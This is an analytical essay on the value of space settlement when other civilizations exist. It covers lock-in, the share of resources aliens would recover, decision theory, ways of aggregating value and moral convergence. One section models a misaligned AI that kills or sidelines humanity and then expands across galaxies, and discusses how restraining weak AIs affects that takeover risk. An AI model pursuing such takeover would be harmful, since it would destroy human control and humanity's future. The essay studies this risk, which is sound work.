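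Supporters of lock-in disagree about how well it has been established. *AGI and lock-in* makes the most detailed case for it, while *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay by someone who relies on lock-in to argue that this century matters enormously, treats it as one of the weakest parts of that argument. There seems to be good evidence that information could be stored for a billion years, but much weaker evidence that an institution could last that long, since no institution on Earth has lasted even 10,000 years without changing a great deal. But past institutions were made up of people who died and whose children disagreed with them, so their record is weaker evidence than it seems about institutions run by copies of one mind.

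### Whether the first division lasts

Control of a territory and the values of whoever controls it can change independently. Forethought's discussion of star systems is mainly about control. If a star system is much easier to defend than to take, whoever gets it first can keep it indefinitely, so the first allocation matters enormously.

Forethought considers several ways to make that allocation. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power at the start of space settlement would hold nearly all resources from then on. An auction would do the same for whoever was richest at the time. Even a carefully designed procedure could lock in a mistake. Owners could still trade star systems or give them away, but their final holdings would depend heavily on their initial ones, since a group that began with nothing would have little to trade.

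Castles and trenches each favoured the weaker side until new weapons ended that advantage. Forethought's argument therefore requires a defensive advantage to last until no important weapons are left to invent, and to still hold then. Forethought considers this plausible but not certain.

The argument is weakest at the scale for which Forethought makes it, because neighbouring stars are only a few light years apart. If two systems are 5 light years apart, a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light arrives about 200 days after the light from its launch, and the information used to aim a laser is only 10 years old when the beam arrives. Defence may still win between two equal systems. But a galaxy has at least tens of billions of stars, and a large coalition could use the resources of many to attack one. If holding a system required a fifth of its resources, a small owner might well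 sell or surrender, and ownership within the galaxy would slowly become concentrated.

The distances that protect a defender are hundreds of thousands of times longer between galaxies than between stars, so the first division of territory is more likely to last there. But independent civilizations can't hold an auction or agree on a fair procedure before they meet. Their shares depend on when they started, how fast they travelled and where their neighbours were. If Hanson and colleagues are right that other civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, much of that division has already happened.

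At the largest scale, the division would become permanent even if attacking were easy, because conquest, trade and gifts between groups of galaxies would be impossible in the era of isolation. Before then, neighbours could exchange border galaxies, and a merger could change the goals on both sides of a border without moving it.

Inhabitants of the same galaxy group will be able to stay in contact even after cosmic expansion has isolated the groups from each other. The Local Group's galaxies will probably merge into one, and its inhabitants will be able to fight, trade and persuade each other for as long as they have energy. So a region's outer borders could be fixed forever while ownership and values inside each of its groups continued to change. Founders who want their values to last have to preserve them separately in every group, using only what they sent there before contact ended.

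Strong defences would also weaken the selection that Hanson describes. A galaxy that nobody can profitably attack does not have to match its neighbours' growth or efficiency to survive, so its owners can use nearly all their resources for what they value. The same security would protect a galaxy run by locusts, although by then they would have nowhere left to expand.

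## What is lost if we do not expand and others do

If humanity dies out or never expands, other civilizations may settle the galaxies we would have settled. A neighbour that would have stopped where it met us could keep expanding. The loss to the universe therefore depends on how much of our space others would take and what they would do with it.

### The recovery share

Suppose that we would use resources R if we expanded, and would make value u with each unit of them. The recovery share, s, is the fraction of R that other civilizations would claim if we never expanded, and w is the value they would make with each unit. Those resources produce Ru if we expand and sRw if we don't, so our expansion adds

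R(u − s·w)

Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, puts s at 84% as a best guess. With R = 100 and u = 1, that gives:

| Value others make per unit (w) | Value of those resources without us | What our expansion adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as much as we would) | 84 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 58 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| −1 (as much harm as we would do good) | −84 | 184 |

If the others make nothing of value, the result is the same as if we were alone. If they do harm, our expansion is worth more than it would be in an empty universe, because it also keeps them out. If they would do more than about 1.19 times (1/0.84) as well as we would, the universe would be better off without our expansion.

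Some people expect expansion to be bad whoever does it. Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* argues that settling space would probably produce astronomically more suffering than life on one or a few planets. If so, u and w are both negative, and our expansion improves the outcome only if the civilizations it displaces are more than 1.19 times as bad as we are.

### Where the figures come from

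Riché divides the question into two hypotheses. The saturation hypothesis is that others would claim most of the resources we would have used, so s is high. The similarity hypothesis is that they would create about as much value per unit of resources as we would, so w is close to u. If both hold, total value would be about the same whether or not an expanding civilization ever comes from Earth, which Riché calls existence neutrality.

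The values of s come from two earlier models. A conservative 64% comes from Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. Finnveden scattered about 100,000 points through a sphere of space to represent some 400 billion galaxies. He then simulated civilizations that start at random and expand at 80% of the speed of light, until 60 billion years after the Big Bang. For each point, he compared when another civilization first arrived with when probes from Earth would arrive. Averaged over many possible start rates, settlers from Earth were first to only 5% of the space they could reach. If Earth had not expanded, others would eventually have reached 64% of that 5%, and the other 36% would have stayed empty.

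The 84% comes from Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which gives each possible universe a "decision-worthiness". This is the universe's prior probability, times the number of copies of us whose civilizations go on to expand, times the volume each of those civilizations would get. Riché estimated s from one of the report's graphs, getting 82% by eye and then 84% by measuring areas in pixels, so the second digit isn't reliable.

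Both figures count the choices of exact copies of us elsewhere in a very large universe. Purely causal reasoning leaves the copies out, and under it Riché considers the saturation hypothesis mostly incorrect. The recovery share is then at most about 1% with Finnveden's densities and at most 50% with Cook's.

### Why the decision theory matters so much

A theory of choice affects which of the universes we might be in should count most when we decide what to do, without changing how many galaxies aliens would settle in any of them.

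A simple model from Riché shows how this works. All civilizations start at the same moment, at random places, and expand at the speed of light. Let D be the expected number of other civilizations in a volume as large as the one we could reach. For any galaxy within our reach, the chance that nobody else could get there is e^(−D), so our expansion adds that fraction of our reach to what civilizations settle in total. But we would own more than that, because we would also be first to some galaxies that others could have reached later. At this density civilizations claim 1 − e^(−D) of all space between them, so each ends up with (1 − e^(−D))/D of its full reach on average. Dividing what we add by what we own gives the fraction of our resources that nobody else would recover, and so

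s = 1 − D/(e^D − 1)

| Others within a volume like our reach (D) | Share of our reach we would own | Recovery share | Share we would own × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.05% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 32% | 84% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10% | over 99.9% | 1 |

A causal decision theorist cares only about what a choice causes here. If all the densities in the table are equally likely, each universe matters in proportion to how much of it we would own, which the second column gives. Nearly empty universes therefore matter most, and in those nobody else would recover what we left unclaimed.

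An evidential decision theorist also counts distant copies of us, who will choose as we do. If civilizations are a thousand times more common, so are the copies. Each universe's weight is therefore proportional to its entry in the last column. Nearly empty universes hardly count because they contain so few copies, even though each copy would own an enormous region.

Suppose someone spreads their belief evenly over the twenty powers of ten below D = 10, and treats higher densities as impossible because nobody has taken our galaxy. The recovery share then averages 2% with the causal weights and 65% with the copies included. If the highest possible density is 100 instead of 10, the averages are 2% and 81%. Two people with the same beliefs about the universe could therefore disagree about whether extinction would lose nearly all of our resources or only about a third of them.

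Evidential decision theory gives the higher figure, but so does the self-indication assumption, which leads to the same weights even for someone who reasons causally. (Anyone who adopted both would count the copies twice.) A low recovery share therefore requires rejecting both, which Riché's contrast between causal and evidential reasoning obscures.

It also matters whether we care about total or average wellbeing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, people who want to raise average wellbeing should mostly act as if no other civilization is within reach. Crowded universes contain more copies of us, but each copy's civilization has a smaller effect on the average.

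Riché suggests that someone unsure which decision theory is right should default to the evidential answer because it involves so many more agents, though he grants that the argument isn't fully rigorous. With a million copies and only 1% confidence in evidential reasoning, the stakes would be about 10,000 times larger on the evidential side. But this argument would favor any theory, however implausible, on which we influence enough agents. It has the same fault as the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning about the size of the universe.

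Exact copies are also a narrow group. They all see an unclaimed galaxy, as we do, which limits how crowded their universes can be. If our choices are also evidence about civilizations that only resemble ours, Riché expects a recovery share above 84%. But some of those civilizations could be the neighbours who are supposed to take our space, so the argument for worrying less about extinction gets weaker if they find it convincing too. In the simple model with D = 3, if two thirds of our neighbours neglect their survival for the same reasons we do and die out, the recovery share drops from 84% to 50%.

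### Preventing extinction or improving what spreads

The formula treats survival and improvement differently. Raising our chance of expanding by p adds

p · R(u − s·w)

which shrinks as s grows, as long as w is positive. Improving what we would do with each unit by Δu, if we have a chance P of expanding, adds

P · R · Δu

which doesn't depend on s at all. Other civilizations may be able to replace us, but they can't improve the region we do settle.

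*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the first in Riché's series, therefore suggests that longtermists, who give great weight to how the distant future goes, should work less on preventing extinction and more on making sure that any civilization that spreads from Earth has good values. To estimate how large the change should be, Riché multiplies the 84% recovery share by 90%, a guess at how well others would do per unit compared with us. Others would then recover about three quarters of the value, so preventing extinction would be only about a quarter as important as it would be if we were alone. This reduction applies most clearly to work on nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

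A reader objected that this lowers the value of preventing extinction by at most an order of magnitude, and Riché agreed. That is a small change in a subject where other estimates vary by many powers of ten. A factor of four could settle the choice between two projects that otherwise looked equally good, but it would not matter if one were a hundred times easier. Critics disagree about how much the difficulty differs. Riché points out that some say the same work serves both aims, which contradicts others' claim that one aim is vastly easier than the other.

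The formula covers only the resources of the distant future, so even a recovery share of 100% would leave many reasons to prevent extinction. Extinction would kill everyone alive and end everything people have built, and aliens who arrive hundreds of millions of years later would recover none of that.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing nearly everyone, because it would also destroy the whole future. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* argues that much of this difference disappears if aliens would fill that future anyway. Preventing a collapse of civilization would then be almost as important as preventing extinction, and technologies that might either destroy us or make life wonderful would be better gambles. The essay gives AI and biotechnology as examples, but the two may be very different gambles.

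### When a misaligned AI does the expanding

A virus that killed everyone would leave our galaxies free for other civilizations. A misaligned artificial intelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, might kill everyone and then occupy those galaxies. Nobody would take them back, at least if defence is as strong as Millidge argues. Their resources would produce a total value of Rv, where v is the value the AI creates with each unit.

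Suppose the AI's goals are worthless by our standards, like paperclips, so that v = 0. With R = 100, u = 1 and s = 0.84 as before, the outcomes are:

| Value others make per unit | We expand | Nobody expands from Earth | A misaligned AI expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 100 | −84 | 0 |

If others would do as well as we would, extinction loses 16 and the AI's expansion loses 100. If others would make nothing of value, the two are equally bad. If they would do harm, the paperclips are an improvement, because they take up space that somebody would have filled with misery. (The AI's goals could also turn out to have some value, or to involve suffering, and people disagree about which is more likely.)

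How much is lost depends more on whether an AI expands than on whether it kills everyone. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave the galaxies to others, just as a virus that killed everyone would. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that takes control but keeps humans alive, as we have done with giant pandas. If that AI expanded, all of the value in the table would be lost even though humanity survived.

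Riché concludes that it is worth reducing the chance that a misaligned AI expands, even if we can't make it share our goals. In one scenario, developers have an even chance of building an aligned AI. An aligned AI always expands, and a misaligned one expands half the time, so two thirds of the AIs that expand are aligned. With an aligned region worth 1 and a misaligned one worth nothing, shifting the same amount of probability gains:

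| What the effort achieves | If others recover nothing | If others recover 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer extinctions | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Fewer misaligned AIs that expand | 0 | 0.50 |
| More of the expanding AIs aligned | 1 | 1 |

The middle row gains the most from the existence of neighbours. That gain depends on the neighbours being worth making room for, and many of them may have lost control of their own AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI that destroys its makers can become an expanding civilization. Riché accounts for this by assuming that aliens have about as much trouble with alignment as we do. If the chance of building an aligned AI is only 1%, the 0.50 falls to about 0.015, because keeping our AI from expanding would mostly make room for misaligned alien AIs.

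It is unclear how anyone would keep a misaligned AI from expanding, but Riché gives some reasons why one might not expand anyway. Destroying humanity takes less ability than destroying it and then surviving without it, and developers may train their systems not to care about their own survival. If instrumental convergence holds, though, an AI that did survive would probably expand.

Riché also says that some safety work could do harm, but calls this unlikely. Measures that only restrain weak misaligned AIs might save us from a system too weak to leave Earth, and so give a stronger one the chance to take the galaxies later. This argument omits that the people who restrain early systems hope to use the extra time to learn how to align later ones. It also requires confidence that the aliens who would replace us are good, and nobody has evidence either way.

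### Would others use it as well as we would?

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that if we know nothing that distinguishes our future civilization from others, we should expect it to produce about as much value as they do. We can observe only present-day humanity, and we can barely predict from it what a civilization spread over millions of galaxies would be like. So we would have to find that humanity is strongly abnormal before concluding that its descendants would do much better or worse than average. The essay also argues that evolution and economic pressure are likely to push civilizations in similar directions.

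Riché guesses that others would make 95% to 99% as much value per unit as we would, but gives an 80% chance that the ratio lies anywhere between 0.25 and 2. With a recovery share of 84%, our expansion would add 79% of its full value if the ratio is 0.25, and subtract 68% if it is 2. So the small difference between u and w is an average over cases in which our expansion could do a lot of good or a lot of harm.

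The most common objection is that we have some control over our own future and none over anyone else's. Riché replies that similarity concerns how much value each civilization should be expected to produce, not how much of it we can change. This is right. Other civilizations at our stage can presumably steer their futures too, so we should expect to do better than average only if we have some reason to think we will use our control better. But the objection does show that u is not fixed. If deliberate effort could make our region twice as good as a typical one, our expansion would add 58% of that region's value instead of 16%.

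How much is lost also depends on the values of the person judging. Finnveden notes that if there is no objective moral truth, a person has some reason to expect more from humans than from aliens, because humans are more likely to share that person's values. This matters less to the people Riché is writing for, who want to be impartial between species. People who care specifically about human art, friendship or religion should think that aliens would recover very little of what they value, even if the aliens filled every galaxy.

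Another difficulty is that averages hide how good the best futures might be. Forethought's *Better Futures* considers how likely a "mostly-great future" is if most people, some people or nobody aims at the good. Suppose an excellent future produces 100 per unit of resources and an ordinary one produces 1. A civilization with a 10% chance of an excellent future has an expected value of 10.9 per unit, and one with a 20% chance has 20.8. If ours had the 20% chance and others the 10% chance, our expansion would add 56% of its value. A fairly small advantage in wisdom or luck could make one civilization's expected value much higher than another's, and nobody can rule out that we or others have an advantage of this size.

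The same numbers still support Riché's practical advice. If everyone has the 10% chance of an excellent future, and we are going to expand anyway, raising our chance by one percentage point adds 0.99 per unit. Raising the chance that we expand at all by one percentage point adds 0.11 if we are alone and 0.017 if others would recover 84%. So even without aliens, a percentage point of improvement is worth nine times as much as a percentage point of expansion. *Beyond Existential Risk* also argues for improvement without relying on aliens. Forethought argues that we may live to see lock-in, and that changing what gets locked in could be worth more than preventing existential catastrophe. That seems a stronger basis for the advice than the recovery share, which requires a view about copies of ourselves.

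### What would change the estimate

A later species on Earth could take our place. The planet should stay habitable for another billion years or more, and most complex life would survive many of the disasters that could kill every human. According to Ord's figures, a successor that set out a billion years from now could still reach about 80% of the galaxies we can reach today. If there were a 25% chance of such a successor, the recovery share would be 20%, even in an otherwise empty universe and on purely causal reasoning. But human-level intelligence may be one of Carter's hard steps, in which case it is unlikely to evolve twice in the time left. Fast-expanding neighbours could also take Earth first, or a misaligned AI that stayed on the planet might leave no room for successors.

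Others may reach our galaxies tens of billions of years later than we would, and the stars keep burning in the meantime. Riché guesses that this delay loses about 6% of the resources on average, which lowers the share recovered from 84% to 79%. The loss is small partly because many of the brighter stars would burn out before anyone, including us, could arrive. Riché also gives a 50% chance that most usable energy comes from thin gas, dark matter or dark energy, which would last much longer than the stars. Including dark energy is generous, since nobody knows how to use it.

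In a model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, neighbours may fight until one holds everything and the rest have nothing. If such wars are likely enough, people who care about total value should act as if nobody else is within reach, because expanding in a crowded universe would gain too little on average. Strong defences make such wars less of a concern.

The estimates of how common civilizations are may also be overconfident. Riché argues that admitting more uncertainty would raise the recovery share, but in the simple model this is true only if we count copies. Extending the range of possible densities downward by another twenty powers of ten leaves the evidential average at 65%, because the added universes contain almost no copies of us, and cuts the causal average from 2% to 1%. Extending the range upward by one power of ten raises the evidential average to 81%, but the fact that no one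 has claimed our galaxy limits how high the density could be.

Finnveden also varied the astronomical assumptions. If habitable planets formed early and civilizations develop on them quickly, other civilizations would recover 49% of our space. If planets formed late and civilizations develop slowly, they would recover 81%. If probes launch at 80% of the speed of light and then only coast, others would recover 51%, because the probes slow down over the long distances they would have to cross. Better telescopes and a better understanding of how planets form could narrow this range, but would not settle whether the copies should count.

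## How good a divided universe would be

The calculations about who would take our place assume that doubling a region's size doubles its value. This is a common way to value the long-run future, but some people think each extra good thing matters less once there are plenty of them. Others think a universe with many kinds of good life is better than one that repeats a single kind. We can't use physics to decide between these views, but which one is right affects whether it is good or bad news that many civilizations may share the universe.

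### Three ways of adding up the regions

Suppose N equal regions cover all of space. Each has a 0.2 probability of turning out good, whatever happens in the others. A good region is worth its share of the whole, 1/N, and the rest are worth nothing.

If value is proportional to resources, the expected total is 0.2 for every N. Having more regions only narrows the range of likely totals, because good and bad luck average out. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is

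√(0.2 × 0.8 / N) = 0.4 / √N

A single region is all or nothing. With a hundred regions, the total will nearly always be between 0.1 and 0.3.

With diminishing returns, division also raises the expected total value. For example, if value grows with the square root of the good share, a universe where a quarter of the space is good is worth half as much as one that is good throughout. In the most extreme case, a single good region provides all the possible value. If each of N regions independently has a 20% chance of being good, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.8ᴺ.

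| Regions | Expected total, proportional value | Standard deviation | Expected total, square-root value | Chance of at least one good region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.44 | almost 100% |

These benefits shrink if the regions tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if aligning AI is nearly impossible, it is nearly impossible for every species. Suppose that with probability c a single cause settles all the regions the same way, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two regions is then c, and the standard deviation becomes

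0.4 · √(c + (1 − c)/N)

If c is 0.25, the chance of at least one good region is 72% with ten regions and never exceeds 80%, however many regions there are. The expected total under proportional value is still 0.2.

The kind of correlation matters as well as the amount. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that some obstacle keeps every region from being good, and that without the obstacle each region has an independent 0.4 chance of being good. The average chance is again 0.2 and the correlation is again 0.25, but the chance of at least one good region can't exceed 0.5, however many regions there are. The probability that all regions fail for the same reason limits the benefit of having many of them.

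A civilization can't get these benefits by counting its own galaxies as separate regions, because settlements that one founder sends out with identical instructions are almost perfectly correlated. Unequal sizes also reduce the benefits. If one civilization holds half of space and fifty others share the rest equally, the total value varies about as much as it would with four equal regions.

In the independent case, division looks better overall even to someone who is unsure which rule is right, however much weight they give each one. This is because N doesn't matter under proportional value, and a larger N is better under diminishing returns. The conclusion fails if division makes each region less likely to turn out well, or if one terrible region can spoil the whole.

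### Diminishing returns in a very large universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, raise a problem for anyone who applies diminishing returns to the universe as a whole. Space probably extends far beyond what we can observe and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilizations. Anything we add is a tiny change to an enormous total, and a curve is nearly straight over such a small change. Suppose the universe already holds a million good regions and value grows with the square root of their number. If we added two more, the second would add 99.99995% as much value as the first. Someone with this view should therefore choose almost as if value were proportional to the number of good regions.

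The same reasoning undermines the last column of the table. If one good region anywhere is enough, a universe with millions of independent regions almost certainly has one already, whatever happens within our reach. Someone with this view would have little reason to care about our region's future, unless they suspected that every civilization faces the same obstacle.

One way to avoid this is to apply diminishing returns only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare our domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this view, what happens in our bubble matters in the same way however many others there are.

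They object that such views can reject an option that raises both the best and the worst possible totals without changing their odds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether distant civilizations produce 10 units of value or none. One of our options would add 11 if they produce none and destroy 9 if they produce 10. The universe would then have an equal chance of ending up with 11 or 1, instead of 10 or 0. But if gains have diminishing returns and losses don't, someone who looks only at our own contribution may refuse, because the chance of destroying 9 outweighs the chance of adding 11. This is a serious fault in a rule for judging the value of a whole universe with many civilizations.

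### Variety

A rule that rewards variety applies diminishing returns to each kind of good life separately. Suppose the value of each kind grows with the square root of the space it fills. If m kinds share the universe equally, the total is

m × √(1/m) = √m

Ten kinds are then worth about 3.2 times as much as one kind that fills everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future of almost identical lives, each optimized for wellbeing. If variety matters, such a future could lose nearly all its potential value, even though everyone in it would be happy.

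The best argument that a divided universe has a value of its own is that civilizations with separate origins would probably differ without anyone planning it. A single civilization that valued variety could also produce it by running a different society in every galaxy, and could make sure that all of them were good. But a founder who didn't value variety might fill every galaxy with copies of one society, and independent civilizations offer some protection against that.

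A universe divided between paperclips and staples is more varied than one with only paperclips, but it is hard to see why it would be better. Variety therefore makes most sense as something that multiplies the value of other goods. People also disagree about which kinds of variety are valuable. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* distinguishes "humanity forever" views from views that are more open to change in values. Someone with a "humanity forever" view might see little value in a region of flourishing but very strange minds, while someone more open to change could see it as one of the best things about the universe.

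Another difficulty is that once cosmic expansion has isolated the galaxy groups, no one will be able to visit or learn about more than a tiny part of this variety. If variety is good because it makes lives richer, each group needs variety within it, and differences between groups add nothing. Those differences add value only if a varied universe is better even when no one can see all of it.

### Why small errors could lose most of the value

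So far we have treated each region as either good or worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most futures would fall between these extremes, and that many wonderful-looking futures would achieve only a small part of what was possible. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. They set the value of extinction at zero and use gambles to measure the value of other futures. A future has less than half the value of the best one if a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction would be better.

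One test case is a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion happy people live in freedom, peace and abundance, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. If value is proportional to resources, this society's small scale is a serious flaw, even though it sounds close to ideal. A society that fills only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value it could achieve with all the galaxies within reach, assuming nobody else would use them well.

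People might make other mistakes without realizing it, and there may be no cautious choice that every reasonable view accepts. A civilization devoted to friendship and achievement might waste most of its resources if only conscious experience matters, since it could have created far more bliss. But if friendship and achievement matter for their own sake, a universe of blissful machines without them might be nearly worthless. Similarly, denying rights to digital minds could wrong most of the population, but giving them full votes could let a fast-growing digital population take control, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

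*No Easy Eutopia* gives a simple model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a society that does well on four can still lose nearly all its potential value by doing very badly on the fifth. The average future scores about 0.03, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. If 0.48 is the benchmark for a best feasible future, about 1.5% of futures are mostly great.

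Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this model only to a civilization that starts on Earth, but it can be extended to independent civilizations. If a hundred equal regions each have their own five factors, the regions' average value will be close to 0.03, or about 7% of the benchmark. With proportional value, the universe as a whole then has practically no chance of being mostly great, compared with 1.5% if one civilization held everything. But there is a 79% chance that at least one of the hundred regions is mostly great.

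The model's weak point is its assumption that the factors are independent. A civilization wise enough to get one difficult question right may be more likely to get the others right too. The outlook would be much less bleak if a single trait such as wisdom determined all five factors, because the average score would rise to 0.17 and about 13% of futures would be mostly great.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes a different objection, that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing. This omission is serious for a universe with many civilizations, since some might create more misery than happiness.

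A small fraction of the best possible value can still be a lot of value. According to the discussion thread with Moorhouse, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future, even with all its harm and pain removed. So a universe at 7% of its potential need not be a sad place.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't depend on multiplying factors. The best uses of resources may be far better than typical ones, just as the best experiences seem far better than ordinary ones. If value is proportional to resources, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. Only a civilization that aimed at this arrangement would be likely to produce much of it.

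### Whether separate minds would agree

The number of civilizations would hardly matter if they all eventually aimed at the same good outcome. Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. Realism seems to predict that civilizations will come to agree about values, as they presumably do about the mass of the electron, while anti-realism seems to predict that their values will diverge.

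*Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers what happens to moral values when minds have to reformulate them to fit a new understanding of the world. It describes a spectrum from realist to anti-realist. At the realist end, values that started far apart end up similar, perhaps because they referred to different aspects of the same thing. At the anti-realist end, nearly identical values end up far apart because of small differences in how they were reformulated.

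But being a moral realist or anti-realist doesn't determine whether someone should expect civilizations to agree. According to *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an anti-realist could expect all humans to reach the same ideals after enough reflection, and a realist could expect them never to agree and still think one set of ideals is true. Whether civilizations would agree is therefore a factual question. Agreement among humans is weak evidence about it, because they share a recent evolutionary history and have influenced each other. Civilizations that evolved separately would be a much better test, as long as we set aside rules such as keeping promises, which are useful to almost anyone who has neighbours.

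*Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, is pessimistic about widespread agreement even among humans. Forethought notes that people with very different moral views all value health and wealth today, but mostly because these help with almost any goal. Once everybody has plenty of both, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and their disagreements will matter more. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles, and independent civilizations wouldn't even share a starting point.

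Superintelligent advisers would correct many factual and logical mistakes, but they might reason from whatever starting point their client preferred. Great wealth might not help much either, even though people should in principle spend more on others once their selfish wants are satisfied. Billionaires currently give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year, and some selfish wants, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, have no natural limit.

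If moral realism is true, Forethought expects more agreement about what is right but doubts that people would act on it. The truth would probably strike most people as strange, because it need not resemble what they already want. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, some might avoid learning the truth; otherwise, people might accept it and carry on as before.

If anti-realism is true, people have too many details to agree on. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible must agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, and nothing outside their own preferences would lead them to the same answers.

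Forethought considers both broad agreement among all kinds of minds and almost no agreement more plausible than the common view that humans would agree with each other after reflection but not with aliens or AIs. If the best future is a very narrow target, shared human nature is too vague to lead everyone to it. Only something about the world itself could do that, such as very strong arguments or a quality of good experiences that any mind would recognize, and it should work on aliens too. But if many different futures are nearly as good as the best, shared human nature might be enough, and the common view could be right.

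Forethought also advises people to act mainly as if broad agreement is possible, because the future would then be worth more and their efforts could improve more of it. This may be sensible, but it is not evidence that aliens would agree with us.

The equal 0.2 probabilities in the model of N regions therefore depend on an assumption about ethics. Suppose "good" means good by human standards and only a civilization from Earth has any chance of achieving it. With ten equal regions, the expected total is 0.02, a tenth of what it would be if we held all ten. The civilizations that hold the other nine might consider their own regions very good, and an anti-realist has no neutral standard for judging which side is wrong.

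### Whether moral truth would affect what happens

Even if moral truth exists, it may have little influence on the universe. Buhler, in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, lists seven conditions that a civilization must meet to act on it:

- A moral truth exists.
- It is possible to find it and recognize it.
- The civilization finds something that it takes to be the truth.
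- It accepts this even if it is very counterintuitive.
- What it found really is the truth.
- It succeeds in acting accordingly.
- Its values never drift away again.

Buhler gives no probabilities for the seven conditions. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all seven would hold 21% of the time, which is close to the 0.2 in the model. The regions would not be independent, though, because the first two conditions hold either for every civilization or for none. The chance that at least one civilization succeeds would therefore be at most 64%, however many civilizations there were.

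Buhler also argues that civilizations devoted to moral truth would lose the race for space. In the essay's example, Denmark wants to do what is right and has to spend resources making sure its expansion is safe, while France only wants territory and can spend everything on expansion and weapons. As with other selection for expansionist values, the effect would be small if the extra care only delayed the launch, but much larger if doing what is right meant not expanding or being constantly cautious at the frontier.

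Dai replied that selection might favour moral truth. Perhaps no civilization can become truly powerful unless it is good at philosophy and generally motivated by the results, much as logic and science helped the West become dominant. Buhler took this seriously but answered that the orthogonality thesis would have to be almost completely false, where that thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Another commenter added that the West's rise involved genocide and colonization, so it is evidence that science brings power, not that goodness does. These objections seem stronger than Dai's argument, since a mind could be excellent at finding the truth without caring about what is right.

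The seven conditions are too strict as a test of whether moral truth matters at all. As another commenter pointed out, humans fail several of them and are still sometimes influenced by moral facts in ways that matter. Buhler accepted this, but noted that the more complex or fragile the truth is, the further from it we should expect agents to end up. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that small errors lose a great deal of value, partial influence from moral facts may achieve only a small part of what is possible.

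### What a minority could achieve by trade

Forethought is more hopeful about trade than about moral agreement. If even one person in a million came to hold the right moral view and acted on it, that minority might get much of what it wanted by trading with people who cared little about those things. MacAskill previously thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these have led him to raise his estimate to 5–10%.

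How much trade can achieve depends on which moral view is correct. If value has a low upper limit and small amounts of bad don't greatly reduce it, a minority with the correct view could probably get close to the limit while others give up little. If value is proportional to resources, uses that suit both sides are hard to find, so the minority needs a large share of all resources. Forethought also warns that trade fails if one group holds all the power and doesn't include anyone with the correct view.

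Having many civilizations helps with this last problem. Suppose each region has a single ruler, who independently has a 1% chance of holding the right view. The chance that at least one ruler holds it rises from 1% with one region to 63% with a hundred. This applies Forethought's point to a case Forethought does not discuss. The benefit is limited, because a good ruler with a hundredth of the universe can trade only with civilizations it can exchange signals with. If value is proportional to resources, that ruler also has too little to offer to change the total value much.

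### If preventing suffering comes first

Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argues that space colonization is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, and that it is far from clear that human values would shape the colonization. He encourages people to make an intergalactic future more humane if it happens, instead of trying to ensure that it happens. He also suggests a compromise in which people who want to reduce suffering don't oppose expansion and get stronger safeguards in return.

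From this point of view, many independent powers look dangerous. Each additional power might torture its inhabitants, and defences strong enough to stop conquerors would also stop anyone from rescuing those inhabitants by force. If each region had a 5% chance of being cruel, the chance of at least one cruel region would be about 40% with ten regions and 99.4% with a hundred.

Rivalry could add more suffering, because civilizations might cause it in war or by carrying out threats, which a civilization alone would have no reason to make. Even a small amount could outweigh everything else. If carrying out a threat does a hundred times as much harm per unit of resources as ordinary use does good, devoting 1% of resources to threats cancels the value of the rest. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* notes that conflict involving a lot of suffering is less likely if the aliens we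 meet care strongly about preventing it.

The usual reply is that a single power carries the same risk undivided. If it has a 5% chance of being cruel, there is a 5% chance that the whole universe is cruel, and no one outside it could help. The expected amount of suffering is the same as with a hundred independent regions. So if the badness of suffering is proportional to its amount, as many people with suffering-focused views think, the number of regions makes no difference by itself. What matters is whether

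q + k > s

where q is the chance that an independent power is cruel, k is the additional suffering that rivalry causes, as a share of what a wholly cruel universe would contain, and s is the chance that a single power is cruel. Division is worse if the left side is larger.

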